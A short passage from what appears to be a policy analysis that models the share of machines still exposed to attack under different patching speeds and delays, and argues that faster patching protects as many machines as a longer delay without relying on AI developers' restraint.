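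The value of those months depends on how fast people install the fixes. Suppose owners patch 90% of machines within six months, as in the earlier example of work-averse attackers, and a fix is available from the start. After a delay of seven months, 7% of the machines are still open to attack. After four months, 22% are, so losing three months of delay roughly triples the number of exposed machines. If owners patched twice as fast, only 5% would still be open after four months. In this example, doubling the speed of patching protects as many machines as doubling the delay, so a government can compare what each would cost. Faster patching also doesn't depend on every AI developer showing restraint.
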